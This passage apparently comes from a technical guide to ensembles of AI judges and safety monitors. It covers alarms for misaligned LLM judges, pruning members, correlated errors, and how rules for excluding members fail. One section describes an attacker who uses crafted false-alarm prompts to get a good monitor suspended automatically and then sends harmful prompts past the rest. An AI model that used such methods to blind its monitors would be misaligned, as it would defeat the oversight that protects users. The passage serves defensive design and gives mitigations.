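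Corrada-Emmanuel extends the method to more than two labels in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). GPT-4 and a benchmark's authors each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking each pair as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. One grader gave 5 A's, 10 B's and 10 ties, and the other gave 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on every label. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the highest accuracy that both could reach on every label at about 46%.

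The published votes contradict this conclusion. An answer key with 6 A's, 16 B's and 3 ties fits all 25 pairs of votes. With that key, one grader would be right on 5 of the 6 A's, 10 of the 16 B's and all 3 ties, and the other on 4 of the 6 A's, all 16 B's and all 3 ties. Both would score above 60% on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. The reasoning behind the alarm is still sound, but an operator who builds one should check the program by constructing such answer keys.

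Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an operator can also enter an existing answer key as one more grader. If that sets off a genuine alarm, the error may be in the key rather than in a member.

No method that uses only votes can overcome a bad majority. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of AI judges, points out that once corrupted judges form a majority, they can imitate any result, and no method can recover the correct one without further assumptions. An operator can use votes to decide when to run a known-answer test, but not as a substitute for the test.

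### Choosing members before deployment

Operators also exclude members when they first assemble an ensemble. Machine-learning researchers call this ensemble pruning and have studied it since at least Margineantu and Dietterich's *Pruning adaptive boosting* (1997). Smaller groups can do better than the full set. In simulations for *Pruning variable selection ensembles* (2017), which is about identifying relevant variables in a dataset, almost any group built by adding members in a well-chosen order was more accurate than all 300 members together.

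The simplest method keeps the most accurate members. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that this is the best choice if errors are independent. When they tested the method on 12 language models that judged whether answers to medical questions were true, it selected four OpenAI models in a row, whose errors were strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges than in its main group, even when the frontier judges came from different providers.

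Another method penalises shared errors. According to *Beyond Truncation* (2026), Zhang and colleagues proposed a classic version in 2006. They put each member's errors on the diagonal of a table and the errors that each pair shares in the other cells, then chose the group with the lowest total. For 1,000 harmful inputs in the running example, each diagonal cell holds 100. The other cells hold about 53 for a pair within the first lineage and 10 for a pair that includes member 5. Each pair appears in two cells, so members 1, 2 and 3 total 616 and members 1, 2 and 5 total 445. The method therefore keeps member 5, which a rule that drops the most frequent dissenter would discard.

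Putting too much weight on avoiding overlap brings in weak members. When Turkmen and colleagues weighed each model's accuracy only against its similarity to the models already chosen, the third model picked had 66.8% accuracy, ranking eleventh of the 12. Their own method adds, at each step, the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct label beyond what the chosen models' answers already provide. With five models, this method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for picking by accuracy. On a general-knowledge test, four models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.4%, while all 13 together had 17.1%. The larger group did worse partly because the combining rule had to learn from many patterns of votes that rarely occurred.

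The gains from selection are modest, and adding models doesn't remove shared errors. Turkmen and colleagues show that if models have accuracy α and their underlying error scores all have correlation ρ, the ensemble's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as more models are added, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 75% and ρ is 0.55, the average correlation in their medical test, this limit is about 18%.

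An operator can also remove each member in turn and see what changes. Kohli did this with nine language-model judges, and accuracy rose after six of the removals. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

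*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a similar check to justify keeping all three of its AI judges. With one judge removed, the other two disagreed on 22% of the items. This shows that the removed judge often had the deciding vote, but not that it voted correctly. Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, and Gemini 3.1 was the strictest.

The result of such a check depends on the voting rule. A 2-of-4 rule ignores inputs that only one member flags, so it can make a member that catches what the others miss look like the one to drop. In the running example, removing member 5 under this rule leaves 505 misses per million inputs, slightly fewer than the 509 left by removing member 1. A better measure is the number of harmful inputs that only one member catches, which is 450 per million inputs for member 5 and about 0.1 for each of the others.

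With one vote per lineage, the operator could save money by removing member 4. If two of the remaining three members of its lineage must flag an input, misses rise only from 51 to 58 per million, and false alarms fall from about 22,100 to 20,900.

### How exclusion rules go wrong

An attacker who provokes false alarms in a good member, as described earlier, may need very few prompts to get it suspended. In 10,000 inputs, member 5 normally dissents about 212 times, with a standard deviation of 14. If the operator automatically suspends members whose count goes three standard deviations above normal, the attacker could get member 5 suspended with about 45 harmless prompts written to make it raise false alarms. The attacker could then send harmful prompts that members 1 to 4 miss. To prevent this, the operator should respond to a rise in dissent by testing the member on private inputs that outsiders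 can't influence, rather than suspending it automatically. Counting dissents per account also helps, since a few accounts may be producing most of them.

Repeated removals can leave the ensemble with a single lineage, even if nobody is attacking the system. Each time the operator drops the member that disagrees most, the rest agree more, which looks like progress. After the operator removes member 5, the share of harmful inputs on which the ensemble disagrees falls from 31% to 18%, but the share that every member misses rises from 0.5% to 5.0%. A fixed minimum number of lineages prevents the ensemble from shrinking to one lineage, provided that the operator installs a replacement before removing the last member of any lineage. The operator should also measure how many harmful inputs every remaining member misses before making a removal permanent.

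Retraining a member can erase its dissent without removing it from the ensemble. Suppose the operator retrains member 5 on past traffic, using the majority's verdicts as labels. These labels mark as harmless the 500 harmful inputs per million that members 1 to 4 all miss because of the common cause, so member 5 learns to miss them too. If it misses the other harmful inputs as often as members 1 to 4 do, its overall miss rate is still 10%, and it passes the same known-answer test as before. Its dissent on harmful inputs falls from 13.9% to 5.0%, and all five members now miss the same 5% of those inputs.

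The safeguard is to take training labels from outside the ensemble, especially for inputs on which the members disagreed. The operator can also keep the old version of member 5, run both versions on the known-answer test, and count the harmful inputs that all five members miss with each version. If the count is higher with the new version, the old one should stay in service.
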